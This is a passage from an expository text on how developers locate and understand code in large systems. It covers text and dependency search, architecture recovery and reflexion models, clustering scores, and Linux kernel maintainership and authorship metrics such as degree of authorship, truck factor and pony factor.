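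In their case study, they searched for the code that sets font properties in Mosaic, which had about 95,000 lines including comments. The tool divided the program into 2,347 pieces, five of which the researchers judged relevant. One researcher, who did not know the program, inspected the results in batches and stopped at the first batch with nothing relevant. Six people in the laboratory suggested queries. The table shows four of the eight the team tried. Precision is the share of inspected pieces that were relevant.

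| Query | Pieces inspected | Relevant pieces found (of 5) | Precision | Rank of the last relevant piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| font | 4 | 0 | 0% | 89 |
| font style large small regular family | 9 | 3 | 33% | 13 |
| font style bold italics large small regular | 15 | 5 | 33% | 11 |
| font family style bold italics size small regular medium large | 49 | 5 | 10% | 10 |

The most obvious query did worst, partly because "font" appears throughout a browser's code and partly because the searcher stopped after four pieces, just before a relevant one. The last query gave the best ranking, but the stopping rule made the searcher read 49 pieces to be sure of finding everything. Grep did worse than either, returning 1,168 matches for "font" in 24 files, in no order of importance.

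This is one concept in one program, and the researchers themselves decided which pieces were correct. Like PFIS, the model of information scent, the method depends on the original programmers having chosen good names.

### Following connections

Static methods start from a piece of code and follow its connections, such as calls and shared data, without running the program. In Chen and Rajlich's version, the developer picks a starting function, the tool proposes its neighbours, and the developer marks each as relevant or not, which the tool uses to propose more. For one change to Mosaic, a developer inspected only 22 of its 984 functions.

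Nearly everything in a program eventually connects to everything else, so these methods tend to return too much. Robillard's technique reduces the clutter by ranking the neighbours, favouring code with few connections overall and many to what the developer has already marked as relevant. Suppose the developer has marked `late_fee` and `send_letter`. Both call `write_log`, but so do 200 other functions, so that connection is weak evidence of relevance. If both also use `letter_limit`, which nothing else in the program uses, `letter_limit` is a much better suggestion.

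Some connections between functions don't appear as calls. In Biggerstaff and colleagues' debugger, the routine that takes over at a breakpoint doesn't appear in any call graph because the hardware starts it. Their imagined user finds it by asking which other functions use the breakpoint data.

The Mosaic study allows a direct comparison of text search and dependency search, because Chen and Rajlich had already looked for Mosaic's font code by following dependencies. Only three of the five pieces of code that Marcus and colleagues found with text search were in the earlier results. The dependency search had missed `PSfont`, which sets the fonts for printing, because it started from a menu with no explicit link to that function. The text search ranked `PSfont` first for every query except "font", but it missed one function and three variables that Chen and Rajlich had found. The variables were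 in large blocks with many unrelated ones, so their words barely affected the ranking.

The two teams also disagree partly because they counted different code as correct. Chen and Rajlich wanted everything that would change if someone added a font size called Tiny, whereas Marcus and colleagues wanted the code that defines font properties.

### Why combining methods helps

The methods produce different kinds of errors, so one can often remove the errors of another. A search of the library program for "late letter" might give a high rank to a function that writes to suppliers about late deliveries. That function did not run when the girl returned her book, so a record of the run rules it out. The same record includes `mark_returned` and `print_receipt`, which have nothing to do with letters, but the text search ranks them low.

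With SITIR, a tool by Liu and colleagues, the developer runs one scenario and types a query, and the tool ranks only the functions that ran. In tests on the text editor jEdit and the programming environment Eclipse, it generally placed relevant functions higher than text ranking or a purely execution-based ranking did. Software reconnaissance needs at least two scenarios, so SITIR also saves the developer from having to invent a second one that differs in the right way.

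Following connections in the code can then find parts that neither method picked up. A tool called Cerberus combines all three. Eaddy and colleagues tested it on Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript, after locating the code for more than 400 of its features by hand. Cerberus did better than the single methods they compared it with. The result calls for some caution because they built both the tool and the test, although other groups have since used the Rhino data.

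Combining feature location techniques mostly helps with finding a first relevant function. Revelle and Poshyvanyk measured how much of the relevant code several combinations found, and none did particularly well.

### How researchers decide what the right answer is

To score these tools, researchers need a list of the correct functions, called a gold set. They usually build it from past changes. Bug reports are numbered, and developers often put the number in the message that accompanies a repair, so researchers can match each report to its repair and treat the functions that changed as the correct ones. Dit and colleagues published gold sets, mostly made this way, for 580 reports and requests in five programs, including 272 from jEdit.

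Building the gold set from past changes takes little effort and uses real work, but a past change is a poor record of what a developer needed to find. Suppose report 512 is the complaint about a letter for a fee the member had already paid. The developer repairs `mark_returned` and corrects a spelling mistake in `print_receipt` at the same time, so both functions enter the gold set. Suggesting `print_receipt` then counts as correct, while suggesting `late_fee` or `send_letter` does not, though a developer would probably have to read both to see why the letter went out. Another developer might have made `send_letter` check for payments first, which would have produced a different gold set.

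Dit and colleagues acknowledge that sets of relevant code taken from past changes can contain irrelevant changes and cover only a small part of a feature, unless the original developers check them. Programmers' own judgments of which code is relevant also sometimes agree poorly. A tool with low precision may therefore be suggesting useless functions, or relevant ones that the repair did not change.

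Comparisons between tools are weaker still. Of the 58 papers in the survey that introduced a technique, only 22 compared it with existing ones, and three used a benchmark, a data set shared with other researchers. Two teams could both test on Eclipse but use different versions, bug reports and measures. Dit and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet say which method was best.

### Whether finding the place amounts to understanding it

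A tool can score well without helping programmers. De Alwis and colleagues had 18 professional programmers plan two changes to jEdit, the first with Eclipse alone and the second with one of three exploration tools added. The tools had no measurable effect on how difficult the programmers found the task or how well they stayed focused on it. This result is more discouraging because practice should have helped in the second task, but with about six people per tool, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Differences between the tasks and between programmers' strategies seemed to matter more than the tools.

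The industrial users of DESIRE, the tool set that included DM-TAO, weren't looking for full understanding either. By 1992, people at more than a dozen sites had used it, and Biggerstaff and colleagues report that many were under pressure to get somebody else's code running. Following the as-needed strategy, they looked at a few overview charts, went straight to the parts that failed, and mostly skipped the more thorough analyses.

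A comparison by Wilde and colleagues suggests that the way people find code affects what they learn about it. Three teams looked for two features in an old Fortran program, each using a different method: grep, software reconnaissance or dependency search. Grep was the fastest and least reliable, and the team using it did not understand the code well enough. Reconnaissance was the next fastest, but its results could lack the context needed to make sense of them. Dependency search was the hardest to use and gave the best understanding of the relevant code. Only one team used each method, so the differences may come from the teams rather than the methods. The suggestion is still plausible, since a developer who examines and rejects neighbouring functions learns something about each.

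Language models trained on large amounts of text and code already contain much of the general knowledge about airlines and debuggers that DM-TAO's builders had to enter by hand. They can connect "overdue reminder" to `send_letter` even when neither "overdue" nor "reminder" appears in the code. A model that can also open files and run programs can use all three families of method in turn. The 1993 prediction that concept assignment would probably never be fully automated now seems less likely to hold, though a model can still be wrong about one library's unusual rules.

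Measuring a model's accuracy against past repairs has the same gold set problem. For public projects, the model may also have seen the repair during training.

If the model correctly points the developer to `mark_returned`, the developer still has to work out why the function sometimes fails to record a return and what else relies on it. Developers can work faster without understanding the code better, as the students in Qiao and colleagues' study did.

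For the stolen-card fault, locating the code is the easy part. A developer asked to change the late fees would correctly reach `late_fee` by any of these methods, and line 17 would look sensible. A search for every function that sets `member.blocked` would reveal the conflict, but the developer would have to suspect a conflict before making that search.

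## Architecture recovery: comparing the intended structure with the code

A rule such as "only the code that manages member records may block or unblock anyone" might have prevented the stolen-card fault. The programmer who wrote the stolen-card function would then have had to work next to `late_fee`.

Such rules are part of a system's architecture, the large-scale arrangement of its parts and the connections between them. The intended architecture is the structure developers believe a system has or want it to have, and the actual architecture is the structure of its code. Architecture recovery means working out the actual architecture from the code, often to compare it with the intended one.

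Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, defined an architecture as a set of elements, their form and the rationale behind them. The elements are the parts that process data, the data itself, and connections such as function calls. The form restricts how the elements may relate to each other. A tool can extract the elements and much of the form from code, but the rationale is usually what Levy and Feitelson call unboxable knowledge.

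### Drift and erosion

Architectural drift is the growing gap between the intended and actual architecture as developers change a system. Perry and Wolf used the word more narrowly, distinguishing drift from erosion. Erosion comes from breaking the architecture's rules, which they compared to removing load-bearing walls. Drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. It causes fewer disasters, but it makes the design less coherent and harder to see, so people later break its rules more easily.

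In the library program, a developer who lets the desk screens change `member.blocked` directly causes erosion. If three developers each write their own function to display a fee, they break no rule but cause drift in Perry and Wolf's sense. Later writers often ignore the distinction. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021), a study of practitioners' views, notes that people often use "erosion" for the whole gap.

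Perry and Wolf argued from analogies with buildings and had no measurements. To measure the gap between the intended architecture and the one in the code, researchers need both, and the intended one is often harder to get because few projects write it down.

### The Linux kernel in 1999

*Linux as a Case Study* (Bowman, Holt and Brewster, 1999) compared the intended architecture of the Linux kernel with the structure of its code, which then had about 800,000 lines in 1,682 files. The existing documents described individual subsystems but not the overall structure, so the researchers put together an intended architecture from those documents and from descriptions of the related systems Unix and Minix.

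It had seven subsystems with 19 dependencies between them. The subsystems were the process scheduler, the memory manager, the file system, the network interface, communication between processes, initialisation, and a library of shared routines. The memory manager, for example, depends on the file system because it moves some of the contents of memory to disk when space runs short.

They then extracted the actual architecture in four steps:

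1. A tool listed which functions call each other and which variables they use.
2. The researchers assigned every file to a subsystem by hand, going by its folder, name and comments, and reading the code only as a last resort.
3. Another tool combined the connections between files into dependencies between subsystems.
4. The researchers looked at the result and moved some files to more suitable subsystems.

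The code had 37 dependencies out of a possible 42 (each of the seven subsystems could depend on the other six). The documents had therefore missed at least 18, nearly half of those in the code. Bowman and Holt found several reasons:

- The documents overlooked some uses. All parts of the kernel use the communication subsystem to coordinate their work, but the documents suggested that only user processes did.
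- Developers had spread some jobs over several subsystems. One special file system reports on the kernel's status, and the code that does the reporting is all over the kernel.
- Some calls went the opposite way. The researchers expected file systems that reach other computers to call the network code, but the network code called two of them directly.
- Developers had bypassed the official routes between subsystems to make the kernel faster.
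- Some dependencies seemed to exist only for convenience. One programmer's comment said that the code didn't belong in its file but that anywhere else was "probably as bad".

The count makes the system look more tangled than it is. A subsystem had 240 files on average, so one subsystem could depend on another through any of over 57,000 pairs of files, and a single connection was enough to count. The scheduler depended on the device drivers through one function that prints messages on the screen. Bowman and Holt suggest leaving that dependency out of the intended architecture, because a diagram with every connection is too complicated to be useful.

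They also found more dependencies than they expected inside the file system, but its parts were far from fully connected. The file system's design hides the differences between disk formats from the rest of the kernel, and they judged that adding another format would still be fairly easy. The kernel has grown more than fiftyfold since then, so the many dependencies between its subsystems didn't stop people from extending it.

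The comparison is also weaker because Bowman and Holt didn't ask the kernel's developers what structure they had in mind. Some of the 18 missing dependencies may have been known to every maintainer and just left out of the documents. The match between the two architectures' seven subsystems means little, because the researchers used the intended architecture as a guide when they sorted the files into subsystems.

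### Reflexion models

*Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) describes how engineers can test the structure they already have in mind against the code. The engineer draws the expected modules, with arrows for the connections between them. A tool extracts the actual connections from the code. The engineer then writes a map that assigns parts of the code to modules, and a second tool uses it to compare the drawing with the code.

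Suppose a developer thinks of the library program as three modules. Desk contains the screens and printing, Loans keeps track of books, and Members keeps records of people and their debts. The developer expects three arrows:

- Desk uses Loans, to record returned books.
- Loans uses Members, to charge late fees.
- Members uses Loans, because the letters should list the books a member still has.

The map assigns `scan_book`, `print_receipt` and `report_stolen` to Desk, and `return_book` and `mark_returned` to Loans. It assigns `late_fee`, `send_letter`, `find_address` and the members' data to Members. The tool finds four connections between modules.

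| Connection in the code | After mapping |
|---|---|
| `scan_book` calls `return_book` | Desk → Loans |
| `return_book` calls `late_fee` | Loans → Members |
| `return_book` calls `print_receipt` | Loans → Desk |
| `report_stolen` sets `member.blocked` | Desk → Members |

If H is the set of arrows the developer drew and M is the set the tool found, the results are

agreements = H ∩ M

unexpected dependencies = M − H

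missing dependencies = H − M

where H ∩ M means the arrows in both sets and M − H means those in M but not in H.

| Arrow | Drawn | Found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk → Loans | yes | yes | agreement |
| Loans → Members | yes | yes | agreement |
| Members → Loans | yes | no | missing |
| Loans → Desk | no | yes | unexpected |
| Desk → Members | no | yes | unexpected |

(Murphy and colleagues called these three results convergences, divergences and absences.)

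The developer can select an arrow to see the connections behind it. Selecting the one from Desk to Members shows that `report_stolen` blocks members without going through the code that manages their records. This may be the developer's first hint of the stolen-card fault. But if the programmer had put `report_stolen` in Members, the tool would have shown nothing unusual, because a reflexion model can only reveal connections that cross the boundaries the engineer has drawn.

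A missing arrow also needs checking. The letters may really not list the books, or the extraction tool may have missed the connection, just as it would miss the hardware starting the debugger routine.

In their main example, a developer who knew Unix memory management well studied NetBSD, a version of Unix that was new to him and had about 250,000 lines. The extracted data contained over 15,000 calls. His map needed only seven lines, because one line could assign every file with "pager" in its name to a module. He computed and interpreted several models in an hour, not counting the time to extract the calls. He found that the file system made unexpected calls to the Pager module, and concluded that these were optimisations. Anyone planning to change either module would want to know about these calls.

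Comparing the intended structure with the code is top-down comprehension of a whole subsystem. In Brooks's theory, readers look for evidence in the places they choose to read, while the tool compares the engineer's expectation with every connection it has extracted. The tool can't explain an unexpected connection, so the engineer still has to read the code behind it.

The number of unexpected arrows can be informative too. Murphy and colleagues modelled a compiler that students at the University of Washington found difficult to change. The researchers found meaningful unexpected dependencies between almost every pair of modules, which they thought partly explained the difficulty.

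### An engineer's model of Excel

The largest test came from a Microsoft engineer who wanted to extract components from Excel as an experiment. Murphy and Notkin (1997), in *Reengineering with reflexion models*, report that Excel had about 1.2 million lines and that the engineer, who had been at Microsoft for over ten years, computed his first model in a day. He spent four weeks refining it, recomputing it several times a day, and his map grew to about 1,000 entries. An early version of the tool took 40 minutes to compute a model of Excel, which was too slow for engineers to work by trial and error, so Murphy and colleagues made it much faster.

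According to *Experimental re-engineering*, a University of Washington lecture slide on the case, the model had 15 modules, with 81 agreements, 46 unexpected dependencies and 15 missing ones. Even someone with long experience at the company had not predicted 36 per cent of the dependencies in the code. It is unclear from the slide whether these figures come from an early model or the last one. If they come from the last, he may have left some unexpected dependencies out of the model because they didn't matter for his task. Murphy (1996), in *The Software Reflexion Model Technique*, says that engineers can stop refining their model at any time and need to include only the parts relevant to the task.

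The engineer estimated that learning Excel's code equally well by other available methods might have taken up to two years. This is the most impressive figure in the literature on reflexion models but also one of the weakest, because he was guessing about something he hadn't done, and nobody tested what he knew after the four weeks. The evidence that he found the method useful is better, since he kept using it and planned his work from the results.

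### Grouping code automatically

Reflexion models need an engineer with expectations about the code's structure. Automatic recovery tools instead try to find the modules by clustering, which means grouping related items. Most group files by the connections between them, while others compare the words in the files.

Bunch, one of the best-known tools, searches for the grouping with the highest score on a formula that rewards connections inside groups. In one version of the formula, the score of a group is

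CF = μ ÷ (μ + 0.5 × ε)

where μ is the number of connections inside the group and ε is the number between it and other groups. The score of the whole grouping is the sum over all groups.

Six functions from the library program have five calls between them. `return_book` calls `mark_returned`, `print_receipt` and `late_fee`; `late_fee` calls `send_letter`; and `send_letter` calls `find_address`. Here are three ways to group the functions.

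| Grouping | Score |
|---|---|
| All six together | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |
| `return_book`, `mark_returned`, `print_receipt`, `late_fee` / `send_letter`, `find_address` | 3 ÷ 3.5 + 1 ÷ 1.5 = 1.52 |
| `return_book`, `mark_returned`, `print_receipt` / `late_fee`, `send_letter`, `find_address` | 2 ÷ 2.5 + 2 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 |

The third grouping scores best and comes close to the developer's modules. But it puts `print_receipt` with the functions that manage loans, because only `return_book` calls it. The developer put `print_receipt` in Desk because it deals with a printer on the librarian's desk, and the calls don't contain that information.

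### Scoring a recovered architecture

To score a tool, researchers need a reference architecture, often called a ground truth, that someone who knows the system has approved. The most common measure, MoJoFM, counts the fewest steps that would turn the tool's grouping into the reference. A step either moves one item to another group or joins two groups. The formula is

MoJoFM = (1 − steps needed ÷ steps needed from the worst possible grouping) × 100

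In the example, moving `print_receipt` into its own group would make the third grouping match the developer's modules. The worst grouping of these six functions needs three steps, so the score is (1 − 1 ÷ 3) × 100, or about 67.

In *A comparative analysis of software architecture recovery techniques*, Garcia, Ivkovic and Medvidovic (2013) tested six techniques against reference architectures for eight open-source systems. Two techniques usually did better than the rest, but the researchers wrote that even the best had "surprisingly low accuracy".

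Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Software Architecture Recovery Techniques Using Accurate Dependencies*, suspected that poor input was part of the cause. Earlier comparisons had used include dependencies, which record that one file declares it may use another. A file can make this declaration without using anything from the other file, and the declarations miss most of the real links between the main files. In Bash, a program for typing commands to a computer, they showed four links between main files when there were actually 1,035. Lutellier and colleagues replaced include dependencies with symbol dependencies, which record the functions and variables that files actually use.

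The new data raised MoJoFM scores by seven points on average, but the scores remained low and uneven. The table shows each system's lowest and highest scores with the new data, leaving out one run that didn't finish. The last column comes from an extended version of the study, *Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques* (Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues, 2017), and gives the score for using the project's folders as the modules, with no recovery tool.

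| System | Lines of code | Lowest score | Highest score | Folders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchStudio (a tool for designing architectures) | 55,000 | 25 | 77 | 88 |
| Hadoop (data processing) | 87,000 | 15 | 49 | 63 |
| Bash | 115,000 | 28 | 59 | 57 |
| ITK (image analysis) | 1 million | 31 | 62 | 59 |
| Chromium (a web browser) | 9.7 million | 23 | 70 | 69 |

The folders did better than every tool on two systems and nearly matched the best tool on the others. The tools' scores also overstate their typical performance, because the researchers reported only the best result for each technique in 2015. When they used averages in 2017, only one technique, ACDC, was consistently better than k-means, a basic general-purpose clustering algorithm.

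A poor result can also get a middling MoJoFM score. ACDC scored 56 on ITK, although none of its groups matched a reference group by more than half. It scored 70 on Chromium after dividing the browser into more than 2,000 groups, while the reference has only 67 groups. Joining the extra groups takes over 1,900 steps, but Chromium has 18,698 files, so this lowers the score by only about ten points. A developer would find 2,000 groups much less useful than 67.

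### What a reference architecture costs

Garcia, Krka and colleagues (2013), in *Obtaining Ground-Truth Software Architectures*, recovered reference architectures for four open-source systems of 70,000 to 280,000 lines, taking an average of 107 hours per system. They explain that few engineers know a system well enough to do this, and those few have little time. They therefore did most of the work themselves and asked the engineers for limited but critical help.

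Lutellier and colleagues spent two years in meetings and emails working out a reference architecture for Chromium. When they showed one of its developers the groups that the recovery tool ACDC had found, he said most of them made no sense and suggested starting from the way the project organises its modules. They built a draft from the folders and build settings, spent hundreds of hours checking it, and revised it with the developers. Some corrections required knowing what the code was for. For example, they put two modules from separate folders, `webkit_gpu` and `content_gpu`, in one group because both help display content using the graphics chip.

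The folders' score of 69 on Chromium is partly circular, because the reference began as a map of the folders. Lutellier and colleagues argue that the starting point doesn't affect the result after so much manual correction. The folders beat every tool on Hadoop and ArchStudio, which are better evidence because researchers had built those references earlier by another method. Folders do well because developers choose them to express the structure they have in mind, so they may reveal little about the dependencies that developers didn't intend.

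A different expert might also approve a different reference. Lutellier and colleagues used several measures to guard against this, including one that needs no reference, but they had only one reference for each system. A tool with a perfect score would therefore have reproduced one expert's view of the modules, which may not be the view a maintainer needs. *The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance* (2019) examines how useful reference architectures are for maintenance, instead of how accurately tools reproduce them.

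### Decay over time

Bowman and Holt's comparison can't show whether the kernel had drifted, because it covers a single version. The code may have departed from the textbook structure in its first year. To measure drift, researchers have to extract the actual architecture from many versions and know what the developers intended at the time of each one.

Getting many versions of a system is easier than comparing them with an intended structure. Israeli and Feitelson, in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, used 810 versions released over 14 years to track the kernel's growth in lines, functions and system calls (the requests that programs can make to the kernel), along with measures of function complexity such as McCabe's. These measurements don't show whether the kernel's subsystems kept to any plan. Sturtevant, who linked tangled code to lower productivity, also measured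 the code's actual structure without comparing it with an intended one.

Developers' discussions are one possible source for the intended architecture. Monteiro (2014) found that on average 25 per cent of a project's discussions mention design. But very few developers took part in a broad range of these, so a record of the discussions would mostly reflect the intentions of a few people.

### Language models

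A language model can use names, comments and documents as well as calls, so it might put `print_receipt` with the other desk functions, as the developer did. It could also draft the drawing and the map for a reflexion model, which a conventional tool could then check against the code. That would suit a newcomer who has no expectations to test. Alebachew's prototype, which suggests paths through diagrams of a program, is a step in this direction.

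Existing reference architectures, like past repairs, are a poor test of such a model because the answers may be in its training data. Bash's maintainer, for example, has published a chapter on its idealised architecture. A fair test would need a system whose architecture nobody has published, and developers willing to help build the reference. Even a good result would not show whether the model had found the actual architecture or the intended one, since names and comments often describe what the developers meant to build.

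## Repository records: who knows which part of the Linux kernel and other projects

At a conference in Vancouver in August 2018, Linus Torvalds said that "nobody knows the whole kernel anymore", and he included himself (eWeek, *Torvalds Says Open Source Is the Way to Combat Software Complexity*, 2018). After years of looking at patches (proposed changes to the code), he believed he knew the big picture of every area and could tell a right patch from a wrong one. He relied on the people in charge of each area for anything more specific.

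The first version of the Linux kernel, from 1991, had about 10,200 lines. A reader could skim it in under three hours at a line a second, and Torvalds presumably knew all of it.

Nobody has tested what he says he knows now. He could also misjudge a patch, however skilled he is. For example, a patch that introduced the library program's stolen-card fault would look right to anyone who didn't remember line 17 of `late_fee`.

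A codebase of 43 million lines is too large to test programmers on, but researchers can study who worked on which parts. Linux and most other large projects use Git, a version-control system that stores every accepted change, called a commit, with its author, date and the files it altered. These records cover thousands of people over many years, far more than any interview study. They show who changed the code, but researchers have to infer who understands it.

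### The path of a patch

A maintainer is a person responsible for reviewing and accepting changes to a part of a project. Since 2009 the kernel's source has included a file called MAINTAINERS, which records who has this job for each subsystem. If the library program had one, an entry might look like this:

```
LATE FEES
People:  Ann, Ben
Status:  maintained
Files:   fees, letters
```

"Maintained" means someone looks after the code, and "supported" means an employer pays them to do it. A script uses the file to show developers where to send a patch.

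The maintainer reads the patch, answers questions about it, tests it if possible and adds it to the subsystem's tree, a separate copy of the kernel's source that contains the area's latest changes. Every weekday the project combines these trees into a trial version called linux-next. Conflicts between subsystems often show up there, and each maintainer has to fix those in their own part. During the merge window, the maintainers send their collected changes to Torvalds. Some areas have sub-maintainers, so a patch may go through several people before it reaches him.

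*On the Scalability of Linux Kernel Maintainers' Work* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2017) quotes a maintainer who said that rejecting code is easier than accepting it, because whoever accepts it has to review it, fix whatever goes wrong and "maintain it for the next 20 years".

The number of people sending patches has risen quickly this year. Corbet counted them for the Linux news site LWN in *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026) and *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026). Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* gives the figures for version 7.3.

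| Version | Released in 2026 | Commits | Developers | First-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.19 | February | 14,344 | 2,141 | 333 |
| 7.0 | April | 14,251 | 2,362 | 489 |
| 7.3 | October | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 |

Newcomers made up 16 per cent of the developers in February and 27 per cent in October. Many won't stay long. Of the 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and mid-2022, 36 per cent contributed to only one release, and just under 20 per cent were still contributing in 2025.

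Accepting patches is much more concentrated than writing them. By Corbet's counts for Linux 6.19, the 20 most active authors wrote 18 per cent of the commits. Maintainers sign off other people's patches when they add them to a tree, and 20 people made 47 per cent of these sign-offs. Jakub Kicinski made 991 in the 70-day cycle, or about 14 a day.

### How maintainers share the work

Zhou and colleagues studied whether the kernel's growth was overwhelming its maintainers. They used old versions of the MAINTAINERS file to identify who was responsible for each file in each month from April 2009, then measured a maintainer's work by the number of files, the number of commits to those files and the number of people who wrote the commits.

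More than 75 per cent of files had several maintainers, so the researchers divided each file's work equally among them. Suppose Ann maintains one file with one other person and a second file with two others. If the first file gets two commits from one author and the second gets six commits from six authors, Ann's share is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of a file, 2/2 + 6/3 = 3 commits and 1/2 + 6/3 = 2.5 authors.

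The table shows the monthly results for five of the seven parts of the kernel that they studied.

| Part of the kernel | Files, average | Files, median | Commits, average | Commits, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 25.4 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Code for particular processors | 80.3 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Networking | 20.1 | 7 | 5.9 | 1 |
| Sound | 47 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Memory management | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

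The median maintainer has little work, while a few have a great deal. In sound, the average workload is 47 times the median, largely because two people, Jaroslav Kysela and Takashi Iwai, maintain the whole subsystem. About 10 per cent of driver maintainers handled 80 per cent of the work on drivers. In memory management, 80 per cent of the maintainers handled that share, and in the other parts between 20 and 40 per cent did.

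The average maintainer's workload did not grow between 2009 and 2016, because the number of maintainers grew faster than the number of commits. The busiest maintainers' workload may still have grown. The data leave out patches that maintainers read and rejected, and time spent in discussions.

At a meeting of kernel developers in 2015, Torvalds said that he had come to like having a group of maintainers for a subsystem, although many developers were sceptical. Zhou and colleagues tested how much a group helps by fitting a statistical model to the monthly data, adjusting for the individual and the part of the kernel. Output per maintainer fell roughly with the square root of the number of maintainers, so for n maintainers

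total output = n × (1 ÷ √n) = √n

in units of what one maintainer would do alone. If one person can handle ten commits a month, four people handle five each, or twenty between them. So it takes four maintainers to double the output. The square root is a rounded figure. With the exact estimates, four maintainers would handle 2.3 times as many files, 1.9 times as many commits and 1.8 times as many authors.

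Total commits rose with the number of maintainers, n. If extra maintainers had made no difference, the total would have stayed the same and commits per maintainer would have fallen as 1/n. The rise could mean that more maintainers get more done, or that busy files attract more maintainers. The cause is uncertain because nobody assigned maintainers to files at random.

The parts of the kernel also differ in how easily newcomers can join them. Drivers had between 400 and 600 one-time contributors a year, while memory management had fewer than ten. One interviewee told Zhou and colleagues that memory management was tiny but central, with more specialised and experienced people than drivers.

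### Degree of authorship

The MAINTAINERS file lists who is responsible for code, who may not be the people who wrote it. To identify a file's authors, researchers often use a score called the degree of authorship. Fritz and colleagues proposed it as one part of an estimate of what a developer knows, alongside records of which files the developer had worked with. The weights come from an experiment with professional Java developers. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring and Analyzing Code Authorship in 1+118 Open Source Projects*, applied the score to the Linux kernel:

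DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of later changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number of changes by everyone else. Because of the natural logarithm, ln, each additional change by other people lowers the score by less than the one before. Creating a file adds as much to the score as nearly seven later changes by the same developer.

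A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ann created the file that contains `late_fee` and changed it twice, Ben changed it ten times, and Carl changed it once.

| Developer | FA | DL | AC | Score | Compared with the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | 11 | 3.92 | 0.87 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 | 4.49 | 1 |
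| Carl | 0 | 1 | 12 | 2.63 | 0.59 |

Ann and Ben are the authors. Carl fails both tests.

Before applying the formula, Avelino and colleagues had to work out which names belonged to the same developer. Commits from one email address, for example, had six different spellings of Dmitry Monakhov's name. They also had to discard the first 1,206 commits and 4,366 files, because many of the early commits were whole releases that Torvalds had imported. One of these commits mentions five other developers by name, but Git records Torvalds as the only author.

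### The kernel's authors

Avelino and colleagues analysed 66 releases of the Linux kernel, from June 2005 to June 2018. By the last release, 15,873 people had contributed to the kernel, but only 26 per cent were authors of at least one file. Half of the authors had three files or fewer. The ten most prolific had written 43 per cent of the files in the first release and 14 per cent in the last, so the kernel came to depend less on a few people.

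The researchers divided authors into specialists, whose files are all in one of the kernel's subsystems, and generalists, who have files in at least two. Specialists made up 76 per cent of authors in the last release studied and at least 71 per cent in every release. Most driver authors are specialists, as one would expect, because a driver is fairly self-contained. In the core, which includes the scheduler and memory management, only 17 per cent of authors are specialists.

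Torvalds's description of himself fits this pattern, since he claims general knowledge of all areas of the kernel while most authors work in one. Specialists still need to know something about code outside their area. Bowman and Holt found in 1999 that nearly every subsystem of the kernel depended on nearly every other.

Only 27 per cent of files had more than one author, and a quarter of authors shared no file with anyone. Most of these solitary authors worked on drivers, and most had written only one file.

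### Truck factor and pony factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a project's files without a knowledgeable author. The name comes from the question of how many people a truck would have to hit before the project was in trouble. Suppose the library program has eight files, with authors identified by their scores.

| File | Authors |
|---|---|
| fees | Ann, Ben |
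| members | Ann |
| loans | Ann, Carl |
| letters | Ben |
| receipts | Ben |
| reports | Ben |
| screens | Carl |
| backup | Dina |

A program can remove the person with the most files, count the files left with no author, and repeat until more than half have none, because with thousands of authors it can't try every combination of people. Ben has the most files, four, and removing him leaves letters, receipts and reports with no author, which is three files out of eight. Ann has the most files of those who remain, and removing her leaves fees and members with no author too. Five of the eight files now have no author, so the truck factor is 2.

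In 2018, the Linux kernel's ten most prolific authors had written 14 per cent of its files. If the other authors had each written as many, about 36 people would have had to leave before half of the files lost their authors. The real number was probably higher, because the others had written fewer.

The pony factor is similar but counts contributions instead of files, which can give a quite different result. It is the smallest number of people who together made at least half of a project's contributions. If Dina's backup file has 5,200 of the library program's 10,000 lines, the pony factor is 1, even though seven of the program's eight files would still have authors without her.

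In *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects*, Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues (2026) used git blame, a command that shows who last changed each line, to compute pony factors for 80 large open-source projects with 806 million lines in total. More than half of the projects had a pony factor of 3 or less. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 360, followed by Chromium at 263.

Each of the 360 people would account for about 53,000 lines on average. At five seconds a line, rereading that share would take more than 70 hours.

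A high pony factor for a whole project can also hide parts that depend on one person. The text editor Emacs has a pony factor of 9, but its Java port, most of its official documentation and its installation scripts were each written mostly by one person. In the median project, 84 per cent of folders had a pony factor of 1, and in most of the long-lived projects the share was above 80 per cent. Across all projects, 87 per cent of individual files had a pony factor of 1.

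These percentages partly follow from how the pony factor is defined. If only two people wrote a file's surviving lines, one of them must have written at least half, so the pony factor is 1 however evenly they shared the work. Half of the files and folders in the sample had no more than two contributors. The result still matters, because having only two contributors is already a risk, but a pony factor of 1 can describe anything from a file that one person wrote alone to one that two people wrote in equal parts.

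Folders with a pony factor of 1 had a median age of three years, compared with ten years for those with 6 or more. Pilone and colleagues suggest that projects move towards shared authorship as they mature. But they looked at each project at only one point in time, so they can't rule out that folders with few authors are more likely to be abandoned or deleted before they get old.

### Ownership and defects

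A project may be vulnerable if knowledge of its code is concentrated in one person, but the code could also be better because its author knows it well. Bird and colleagues (2011) tested this at Microsoft by counting the minor owners of each binary, a machine-code file that forms part of a finished product. Minor owners are people who contributed only a little to a binary. According to Pilone and colleagues' summary of the study, binaries with many minor owners tended to have more faults.

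Foucault and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven open-source projects. After adjusting for module size, they no longer found a significant relationship between ownership and faults.

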